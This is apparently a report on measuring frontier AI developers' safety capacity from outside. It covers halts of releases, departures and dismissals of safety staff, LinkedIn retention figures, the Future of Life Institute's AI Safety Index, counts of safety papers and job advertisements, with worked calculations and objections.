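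These rates are invented, and the second depends heavily on circumstances. Under the kind of scrutiny OpenAI faced in September, a company whose safety lead had no power might have been half as likely to shelve the model as one whose lead had a lot, which would make the fraction 2 and the probability 67 percent.

A halt that follows a published rule shows whether the framework binds the company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the first GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at the critical level, so the pause roughly fits its promise. OpenAI also paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements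 were in place. Outsiders can compare these events with a written rule, which they cannot do for GPT-6.1 Astra.

Visible halts are rare, however. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the August slowdown may be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Outsiders therefore usually have to interpret the absence of halts. At the rates assumed above, ten consecutive releases without a halt would lower the probability that a safety lead has real power from 50 to 30 percent. That drop is smaller than the rise from a single halt, and there are good reasons to think it should be smaller still.

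A public record that shows no case of a safety lead blocking anything doesn't reveal how much power the lead has. Product teams may fix faults early because they expect a powerful lead to refuse otherwise. A lead without power may not try to block anything because it would be futile. It is also possible that the models were safe enough, or that the tests were too weak to find their faults.

Anthropic's record shows why the authority of safety leads is hard to measure. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company could say this because it has good safeguards or because nobody can make it stop. Two months later, Anthropic told investors in its share offering documents that it had in fact delayed releases so that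 safety measures could keep pace.

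## Measuring departures of safety staff

Outsiders rarely hear that a company has overruled a safety lead, but they often hear when one leaves, and some of those who leave explain why. Departures are therefore the most visible of the five indicators, though a departure rate is hard to calculate.

### What counts as leaving

If a team has $H_0$ people at the start of a period and $H_1$ at the end, and $D$ people leave in between, then

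$$\text{attrition rate} = \frac{D}{(H_0 + H_1)/2}$$

What to include in $D$ is less obvious. People who resign or are dismissed leave the company, while those who transfer leave safety work but stay at the company. Members of a dissolved team may continue the same work in another group, switch to something else or leave the company.

Suppose a safety team has 20 members. During the year, two resign, the company dismisses one, and it moves three to product work. It then dissolves the team and sends the remaining 14 to other groups, where ten keep working on safety. Of the original 20, three have left the company (15 percent), ten no longer do safety work there (50 percent), and none are still on the team (a 100 percent loss). A company spokesperson could accurately cite the 15 percent figure while a former team member cites the 100 percent figure just as accurately.

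### From about 30 to about 16

The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. That August, he said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. AGI safety is research on keeping such systems from causing a catastrophe.

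The fourteen departures were 47 percent of the starting group, which is the "nearly half" in the article's headline. Measured against the average headcount of 23, the attrition rate was 61 percent. Kokotajlo described a steady exodus during 2024. If the departures took place over eight months, the annualized rate was about 91 percent.

It is unclear whom the 16 includes. If it means only the people remaining from the original 30, any new hires would make the team larger than 16. If it means everyone doing the work in August, more than 14 people may have left, because OpenAI could have replaced some of them. With six new hires, for example, 20 people would have left and the attrition rate would be 87 percent.

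Names in the press allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's estimate. Goldman names ten people who left besides Kokotajlo. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published that May, lists eight, including Kokotajlo. Only Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, appear on both lists, so the total is 16 people. That is two more than 14, perhaps because of new hires, or because Kokotajlo left out himself or policy researchers. His estimate looks about right. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but gave no figure.

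The number became less accurate as others repeated it. In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a group that could include people working on the safety of ChatGPT, whom Kokotajlo had not counted. Obsolete's *End of an Era* changed "nearly half" to "more than half". Obsolete also reports that OpenAI had grown from 770 to 1,700 employees in about a year. Over roughly that period, AGI safety staff fell from about 4 percent of the company to about 1 percent.

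Little is known about the group since then. Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed had moved to other teams and were doing similar work there. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left that November, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. McAleese's estimate of 15 technical safety staff in September 2025 is close to the earlier figure of 16, but he worked from published research and did not count governance researchers, so the similarity may be a coincidence. OpenAI has also hired safety researchers since 2024, including at least two whom it later dismissed.

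### The departures of 2026

In February, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked on safety for years. His public letter warned that institutional pressures routinely override safety values, according to a summary on the blog Future Humanism. A day later, Zoë Hitzig explained in the New York Times that she had left OpenAI over its advertising plans, which she considers incompatible with safe AI that serves its users, according to Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026).

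Around the same time, xAI reportedly lost its safety team. The Decoder reports that former employees blamed weak safety standards and also complained that the company was only catching up with its rivals. Several founders and staff left in the same period, and some used money from the merger with SpaceX to start companies. Musk described part of this as a restructuring. No count of the safety team is public, and an attrition rate wouldn't help much anyway, because a team that loses everyone has a rate of 200 percent whether it started with five people or fifty.

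In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that its staff understood the risks of AI but were "locked in a race to get there first". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was therefore not safety staff, though his resignation was the most prominent of the year.

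Three safety researchers then explained their own departures. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic for METR, had planned to write about the move at some point, but did so that week because of Coxon (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind for METR, and his former colleague Bilal Chughtai had also resigned. *‘AI can kill us all’* (DNA India, 2026) reports that both cited the danger of increasingly capable AI.

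At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to its statement in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, in a note printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote of "a significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns.

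The researchers give a different account of the firings. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

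Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher, and that its security staff found some of them had used disappearing messages with him. All three deny sharing confidential information. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier and then opened a sensitive message by mistake. A spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem, so the reason for her dismissal is somewhat unclear.

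The timing doesn't settle the dispute. The three had posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, but a news story about the design of OpenAI's latest model had also prompted a leak investigation. OpenAI has not said publicly what information they allegedly mishandled. An attrition rate would count three departures whichever account is true. The effect on the people who stayed could be larger than that number suggests, since Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns.

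David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in the same period. He wrote that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast.

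A later case came from Anthropic in November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might let the company fall behind. He had led a research infrastructure team, so he doesn't count as safety staff either.

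The departure rates in these cases vary widely with the count of safety staff used. Five of the people who left OpenAI in 2026 clearly worked on safety: Robinson, the three dismissed researchers, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who left in July. They are 33 percent of the 15 safety staff McAleese counted, but would be 5 percent of a safety staff of 100. At Anthropic, Sharma and Benton are 5 percent of McAleese's count of 40 and less than 2 percent of Glass.ai's count of 119. Ranking the two companies on these figures would mostly reflect who counted their staff.

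### Retention figures from LinkedIn

Investors and firms that sell workforce data publish retention figures for whole companies, usually based on LinkedIn. They collect the profiles of everyone who lists a company as an employer, read off the start and end dates, and group people by when they joined. Two-year retention is then

$$R_{24} = \frac{\text{people hired in a period who were still there 24 months later}}{\text{all people hired in that period}}$$

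Measuring retention in a fixed group of hires has an advantage over the attrition rate, because later hires cannot hide losses. Most of the problems come from relying on people's profiles. Someone who leaves without updating theirs still looks employed. If 20 of 100 hires leave within two years and five of them never update, measured retention is 85 percent instead of 80. A profile also doesn't show whether someone resigned or lost their job, and a transfer out of safety work may leave no trace if the person's title stays "member of technical staff".

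Public profiles are still useful for individual cases. Transformer used one to date the departure of Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher at OpenAI. Relying on profiles for job titles is riskier. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*, which draws on Robinson's profile, describes him as leading the Safety Systems team from 2024, while Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as having led transparency work on the safety team. The Mint article also lists Heidecke as head of Safety Systems, so a table compiled from it might show two heads of one team leaving in a year.

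Fast growth makes a company look better at keeping people than it is. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and about 5,300 according to its share offering documents (Sukheja, *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*). If growth was steady, only about two-fifths of those 5,300 had been there for more than a year. If nobody leaves in their first year and a fifth leave in each year after that, Anthropic's attrition rate would be about 8 percent, compared with 20 percent at a company where everyone has been there for more than a year. Zarkesh writes that "not many people leave Anthropic", which could be because staff are loyal, because many of them are new, or both.

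Two-year retention avoids that distortion, but it can only be measured for people hired at least two years ago. At Anthropic, that would exclude the more than four-fifths of staff who arrived after autumn 2024.

Investors and data vendors also have interests of their own. An investor may own shares in a company on the list, or in one that competes with it for staff. A vendor is advertising its data. Either could change the order of the companies without falsifying anything, through its choice of job titles, hiring period and minimum sample. Readers should at least check how many people each percentage is based on. For 20 safety researchers, a measured retention of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points.

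A more transparent method is to take a published list of names and check who still works at the company. Transformer did this with a December 2023 OpenAI post about grants for superalignment research. Of the post's ten contributors, excluding administrative and communications staff, three were still at OpenAI five months later. Goldman's August 2024 list of leavers includes one of the three, Collin Burns. By then, OpenAI had moved another, Aleksander Mądry, out of preparedness. The sample is tiny, and Transformer presumably picked the post because many of its contributors had left, but anyone can check the result.

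### What an exit is evidence of

If a team of 30 normally loses 10 percent of its members a year, chance alone will at least double that loss, to six or more people, in about one year in fourteen. OpenAI's loss in 2024 was too large to explain this way. Even if a quarter of the group normally left each year, 14 or more out of 30 would leave by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues who watch each other leave probably don't, though Kokotajlo did describe those who left OpenAI as "individually giving up".

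A departure rate for safety staff also has to be unusual compared with the rate for other staff, because AI researchers change jobs a lot. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that a group of key employees left Murati's startup, Thinking Machines, in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI. Mint lists eleven prominent people who left OpenAI in 2026, including Robinson. Seven had jobs with no obvious link to safety, such as chief revenue officer or head of robotics. If safety and product teams each lose 15 percent of their people a year, the cause is probably the job market or the company as a whole.

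Public resignations are a poor sample of all resignations. Suppose a developer loses 12 safety staff every year. In one year, three of them publicly explain why they left, and in the next, a famous resignation encourages six to do so. Outsiders who count only public resignations would think departures had doubled, although the total was 12 in both years.

Something like this happened in September 2026. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* presents Coxon as the first in a series of departures, followed by Benton, Engels, Chughtai and Robert O'Callahan of Google DeepMind. But Benton and Engels had left in August, before Coxon's announcement. Zarkesh left at about the same time and wrote about it three months later. A chart by announcement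 date would make it look as if Coxon set off a wave of departures, though at least three of them would come before his post if the chart used leaving dates.

Fear of the technology doesn't distinguish the people who leave from those who stay, either. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, and he still works at Anthropic. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Benton says his criticism is not about one particular company, and Engels enjoyed his job at Google DeepMind. Benton's and Engels's departures are better evidence of how worried safety researchers are about the industry than of how their own employers treated them.

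Transformer reports that Kokotajlo gave up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company. Others may have kept their equity and said nothing. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms in May 2024, but former employees still have confidentiality agreements, and many will want to work in the industry again.

Safety staff who leave a developer can still contribute to the field elsewhere. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, both went to Anthropic in 2024, which reduced OpenAI's safety capacity and presumably increased Anthropic's. Schulman moved to Thinking Machines in February 2025. Benton and Engels joined an organisation that checks developers from outside, and Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to do so. Their work there may well be worth more to the public than it would be inside a developer. To capture these differences, a tracker would have to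 record where people go as well as where they leave.

A measure of departures would also have to record how experienced the departing staff were. A team of 30 with 90 years of service between them might lose three people who had been there for seven, six and five years, which is 10 percent of its members but 20 percent of its experience. Counting years of service would still understate the loss of a leader. Sutskever and Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, made up about a tenth of it at most, but OpenAI disbanded the team in the month they left.

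## How ratings and publication counts score developers

Staff counts, compute shares and departures each describe one part of a developer's safety capacity. Ratings combine many kinds of public evidence into a single grade, which makes them easy to quote, but the best-known ones do not measure staff, compute or money directly. Outsiders can also count the papers that safety teams publish and the jobs they advertise.

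### From evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition, released in July, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral, and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Institute chose them mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard in April, and made sure to include at least one developer each from North America, Europe and Asia.

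The Institute's staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Most of it came from the companies' own publications. The rest came from press reports, outside test results and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. The indicators fall into six domains of unequal size. The third column of the table shows how much one indicator would count towards the overall grade if reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally.

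| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% | B+ | B- | B- |

In practice reviewers set their own weights. Seven outside experts, mostly professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, received the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The Institute converted the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains:

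$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{d,r}\right)$$

Here $g_{d,r}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gave the company in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain.

Anthropic had the highest score, 2.66, which is a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, down from 2.31 in the Winter 2025 edition. This change lowered its grade from a C+ to a C in the published table, although the text of the same edition still lists it as a C+. If six reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from a B to a C, the company's overall score falls by 1/36, or about 0.03. A single reviewer changing one grade could therefore have lowered OpenAI to a C. A change of reviewers could also have done so, since two members of the winter panel had left and one new member had joined.

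### What the indicators leave out

None of the 37 indicators has headcount, compute or budget in its title. The closest is "Technical AI Safety Research", for which the Institute counts each company's safety publications. This count is a proxy for how much research a company's staff do, and the indicator would account for about 4 percent of the overall grade if reviewers weighted its domain equally.

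Three other indicators partly measure safety capacity. "Supporting External Safety Research" covers grants, mentoring and model access, but these go to people outside the company. "Risk Governance" covers whether each risk has an owner and independent oversight, which is closer to authority than to resources. For "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", the Future of Life Institute listed "departures linked to safety governance" among its evidence in the Winter 2025 edition. This overlaps with attrition, but the Institute collects individual cases and doesn't calculate a rate.

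The reason for the gap is fairly clear from the Future of Life Institute's five criteria in its Summer 2025 edition. The Institute wanted indicators that revealed differences in companies' "investments and priorities", and safety staffing fits that description well. But it also wanted enough public evidence to judge every company, and there is hardly any on staffing. In 2026 the Institute said it similarly could not assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

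Reviewers' judgement of a developer's staffing can still affect its grade. In Summer 2026, the reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly higher marks in the safety frameworks domain for having dedicated safety teams, even though neither has published a framework. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and advised the company to build one.

Without staffing numbers, it is hard to tell whether a developer has followed advice to rebuild its safety teams. In Summer 2025, the Institute told OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity". The next two editions don't repeat that advice, and OpenAI's score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 and then fell to 2.28. OpenAI may have rebuilt its teams, or the Institute may have found other problems more pressing. Neither edition reports how many people OpenAI had lost or hired.

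xAI is the company where a loss of capacity should have shown most clearly. Its safety team reportedly left in early 2026, and its score fell from 1.17 in winter to 0.65 in summer. But xAI already had an F for existential safety, the domain that covers alignment research, so there was little room for that grade to fall. Its biggest drop in letter grades was in information sharing, from a C to a D. The overall score moved in the right direction, probably in large part for other reasons.

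### The question about full-time staff

The Institute does ask companies for the missing number. Its survey invites companies with teams focused mainly on technical AI safety research to name those teams, describe their work and give their "Technical FTEs", meaning full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers. The Institute asks them to count each person once, under their primary team, and to separate work on the safety of current products, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research, such as interpretability.

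This is a good question because it settles who counts as technical staff, how to count people who work for two teams, and how to separate misuse filters from alignment research. A company that found Glass.ai's count unfair could correct it in its answer, under a definition that applies to every company.

| Company | Overall grade and score, Summer 2026 | Answer on technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|
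| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Named teams, no number |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Named teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | No answer |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Named teams, no number |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | "10+" |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Did not return the survey |
| xAI | F (0.65) | Did not return the survey |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Did not return the survey |

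Only Z.ai gave a number. Anthropic listed alignment science, interpretability, its frontier red team (which tests models for dangerous abilities), safeguards "and more". Meta named a team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. OpenAI listed eight teams and projects. Google DeepMind returned the survey, but the published table has no answer from it to this question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also declined to give Olson their figures in March. Safety staff are hard to define, which might have excused them then, but the survey supplied a definition.

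The answers in the Winter 2025 edition were much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic named teams but gave no numbers, and the table shows no answer from Google DeepMind or xAI, although both had returned the survey. The previous summer's survey offers even less to compare, because only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (since renamed Z.ai) returned it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025).

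Z.ai, the only company that gives numbers, answered "20~30" in winter and "10+" in summer. The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that the company halved its safety staff in half a year. In winter it named three teams, for evaluation, safety and post-training. Post-training teams work on a model's general behaviour after its main training run, so some of those people were probably making the model more useful. In summer Z.ai named only its Safety Center, which works on the safety of current products. "10+" is also a minimum, so a team of 25 would fit both answers.

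OpenAI's lists have a similar problem. The seven teams and projects it named in winter did not include Preparedness, but the eight it named in summer did. The disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded the team came a few weeks later. Neither list gives the number of people on the team.

The Institute could put more pressure on companies by making the answer about staffing an indicator. Currently, "FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement" records whether a company returned the survey, so a company can get credit for taking part while leaving out its most informative number. The Institute is stricter about whistleblowing policies, which it scored on 29 points in winter, giving zero wherever it found no information. Anthropic got zero for the accessibility of its policy, and by the following summer it had published one. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that includes whistleblower protections,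 may have influenced that more than the index did. Still, a zero for staffing would make a missing answer visible in the grade.

### Objections and replies

The most technical objection is to the reviewers' discretion. Because the Institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, one reviewer can base a governance grade mainly on a company's legal structure and another on how it treats whistleblowers. Individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or half gave an A and half an F. The Institute replies that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider most critical, and that it gives them written standards. For example, a safety framework gets a C if it outlines risks and mitigations but lacks clear thresholds or details of governance. The Institute concedes that discretion makes grades somewhat less consistent. Publishing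 the spread of grades in each domain, without names, would answer much of this objection.

Others distrust the publisher. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that prominent members of the panel share its concerns. The Institute's defence is that the reviewers, whom it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, decide the grades. This is only a partial defence, because the Institute also chooses the indicators and assembles the evidence. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still run a large and effective safety team.

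A panel that worries about catastrophe will probably mark every company down, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. So the finding that no company deserves more than a C+ is weaker than the finding that Anthropic does better than Mistral. But the ranking can also be skewed, because companies get credit on another indicator when their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which leaders can do without hiring anyone.

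The most important objection to the index as a measure of safety capacity is that it rewards disclosure. The Institute largely accepts this, saying that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company with a hundred safety staff who publish nothing could score below one with ten who write detailed reports.

Any effect of returning the survey on a developer's score seems too small to distinguish from other changes between editions. Anthropic scored 2.64 when it did not return the survey and 2.67 in the next edition, when it did. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 when it first took part, but the score of OpenAI, which took part both times, rose by 0.21 between the same editions. When xAI stopped answering, its score fell by 0.52, while that of DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, fell by 0.55.

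Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, the files needed to run and modify a model. It argues that its customers decide how to adapt its models and can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company prevents users from training the safeguards out of a model, and a company can hardly do that once anyone can download the files. But Z.ai also releases its models' weights and scored more than twice as high. Mistral could also publish a safety framework or say who is responsible for risk while still releasing its weights.

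Some of the published evidence also needs checking. On whether each company released the same model version it had tested, the answer in OpenAI's column is identical to Google DeepMind's and discusses "3.1 Pro", a Google model. This is presumably a copying error, but it affects information that a reviewer might well use.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions. As evidence that they care, he said that more than half took part, after little interest at first. Participation did rise from three of seven companies in Summer 2025 to five of eight that winter, and was then five of nine. But only one company gave a figure for its safety staff in each of the last two editions.

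### Three other ratings

The other ratings come no closer to measuring resources. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Staffing could count under governance, which covers who is responsible for each risk and how independent the oversight is. But a company can satisfy these criteria on paper by naming an owner for every risk, even if the owner has no staff. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026.

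AI Lab Watch was a broader effort by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, to assess what companies do to avert catastrophic risks. It credited them for boosting safety research, which he tracked by collecting their publications. As of the Institute's Summer 2026 edition, he had last updated the site on 15 September 2025, and his list of publications ended in July 2025. The Institute has continued the list, which is now much of the site's value.

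Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open developers are about their models. A developer could score well without revealing how many people or chips it has for safety. The Institute lists the index's October 2023 and May 2024 editions among the earlier efforts that informed its own.

Agreement between these ratings about a company is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share evidence. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and draws on the evidence SaferAI collected, although the Index's own reviewers do the scoring. The Index also takes its publication counts up to July 2025 from Stein-Perlman, so a paper he missed could easily be missing from both ratings.

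### Counting safety papers

The publication list contains work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, such as interpretability research and tests for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out research on making models more capable, papers about hallucinations, and the reports that accompany new models. The table gives the Institute's counts, which are zero for Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

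| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Publication counts follow safety staffing only loosely. OpenAI's count was highest in 2024, the year nearly half of its AGI safety researchers left. Papers often come out months after the work is done, and sometimes after their authors have left, so a drop in publications may come too late to warn of a drop in staff.

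Anthropic published about 20 safety papers in 2025 and was on course for about 19 in 2026, while its total workforce was growing rapidly. Its safety teams may have grown much more slowly than the rest of the company, published less of their work, or moved to work that produces no papers, such as monitoring AI agents. The Institute also took over compiling the list of papers from Stein-Perlman in July 2025, which could have lowered the count if it searches less thoroughly than he did.

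A count of zero is also ambiguous. Z.ai and xAI both get a zero, but Z.ai says it has more than ten technical safety staff, who work on jailbreak prevention and safety classifiers, while the reviewers found no safety team at xAI.

Dividing the 2025 publication counts by McAleese's staff estimates for the top three companies gives between 0.3 and 0.6 papers per person. But he based those estimates partly on published papers, so they are bound to agree with the counts to some extent and are not an independent test of them.

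A count of safety papers also doesn't show how much other research a company does. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke tried to account for this. He gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the probability of safety to yes or no and fitted a curve of connected straight segments for each company to show how the chance that a new publication was about safety had changed over time.

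Finke found that the safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, which surprised him most. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

Finke himself called his result an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know. The 90 percent confidence intervals for the companies overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts over about ten years amount to roughly six a year, so reclassifying a single title could change a year's share by 17 percentage points. The analysis also gives a post on a company's front page the same weight as an entry in an index of papers, although the two are different. Finke suggested using preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review)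 and weighting them by their number of authors, which would come closer to measuring effort.

One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed and said he would probably make a second version. The omission affects his most striking finding, because a company that moves its safety posts to another site will look as if it had stopped writing them. Another reader objected that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share however much safety work it does on those models.

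That reader also pointed out that companies rarely publish research that would help competitors build stronger models, so most of the capability work is missing from the total, and better data collection cannot fix this. Finke had expected successful results to become public after about six months, but the reader, who seemed to know the field well, thought frontier labs mostly keep them secret.

The effect can be large. Let $s$ be the true share of research devoted to safety, $a$ the fraction of safety research that a company publishes, and $b$ the fraction of its other research that it publishes. The share an outsider sees is

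$$\text{published share} = \frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)b}$$

Suppose safety is 6 percent of a company's research, and the company publishes half of its safety work but only 5 percent of everything else. Safety then makes up 39 percent of its publications. If the company starts publishing 10 percent of the rest, perhaps because it has more products to promote, safety's share of publications falls to 24 percent, although the research itself has not changed. Finke suggested that this might explain the decline in Anthropic's share, since the teams behind products such as Claude Code had become more vocal.

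His results and the Institute's counts show opposite trends for two of the three companies. Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025 while its safety share fell, and Google DeepMind's papers became fewer while its share rose slightly. These results can both be correct because one is a number and the other a proportion. The number is the better measure of how much safety research a company contributes to the field. Neither is much use for judging how a company divides its effort until outsiders know what it is not publishing.

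### Reading job advertisements

Unlike papers, which describe work that safety staff did some time ago, job advertisements show what a company wants them to do next. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026. A daily record is useful because companies take advertisements down when they fill or cancel a job, so an outsider who looks once a year will miss most of them.

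In an Epoch AI analysis, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted openings from early March 2026 into categories such as sales and research, but gave no figure for safety. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Those shares presumably include both safety research and research on making models stronger. Engineers who build misuse filters or protect the company's systems may fall into other categories.

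The research figure implies that OpenAI was looking for fewer than roughly 50 alignment researchers, unless it was hiring them through unadvertised channels or filling several posts from one advertisement. Its 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of the total, so it was advertising about 700 jobs. Seven percent of those, or about 50, were research roles of any kind. By comparison, 17 percent, or about 120, were for people to help customers adopt its products.

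Job advertisements don't show how many people a company already employs. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

Job advertisements don't show whether a safety team is growing, because companies also advertise to replace people who leave. A team of 50 that loses 20 people in a year and hires 15 ends the year with 45. A team of 50 that loses nobody and hires five grows to 55, after advertising a third as many jobs. Inferring growth from advertisements therefore also requires knowing how many people left.

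Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that AI companies were looking to strengthen their safety teams, citing openings for safety analysts at Anthropic and for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at OpenAI. That may well be right, but job advertisements don't show whether a position is new or a replacement, and OpenAI's head of safety systems left the same month. The OpenAI advertisement is more useful for its base salary of $295,000 to $445,000, which anyone estimating a safety budget can use as the minimum cost of such a researcher, before stock and other benefits.

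Someone could probably calculate a proper safety share from Epoch AI's archive by reading the job advertisements and sorting them by the work they describe. Searching for the word "safety" would not be enough, because it would pick up jobs like OpenAI's opening for someone to communicate its safety work, as well as advertisements that mention safety only in a standard paragraph about the company's mission. It would also miss interpretability jobs that never use the word. The share would measure hiring plans rather than staff, but it would have one advantage over a survey, because a company that wants to hire safety researchers has to advertise publicly for them.

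## How reliable the outside estimates are

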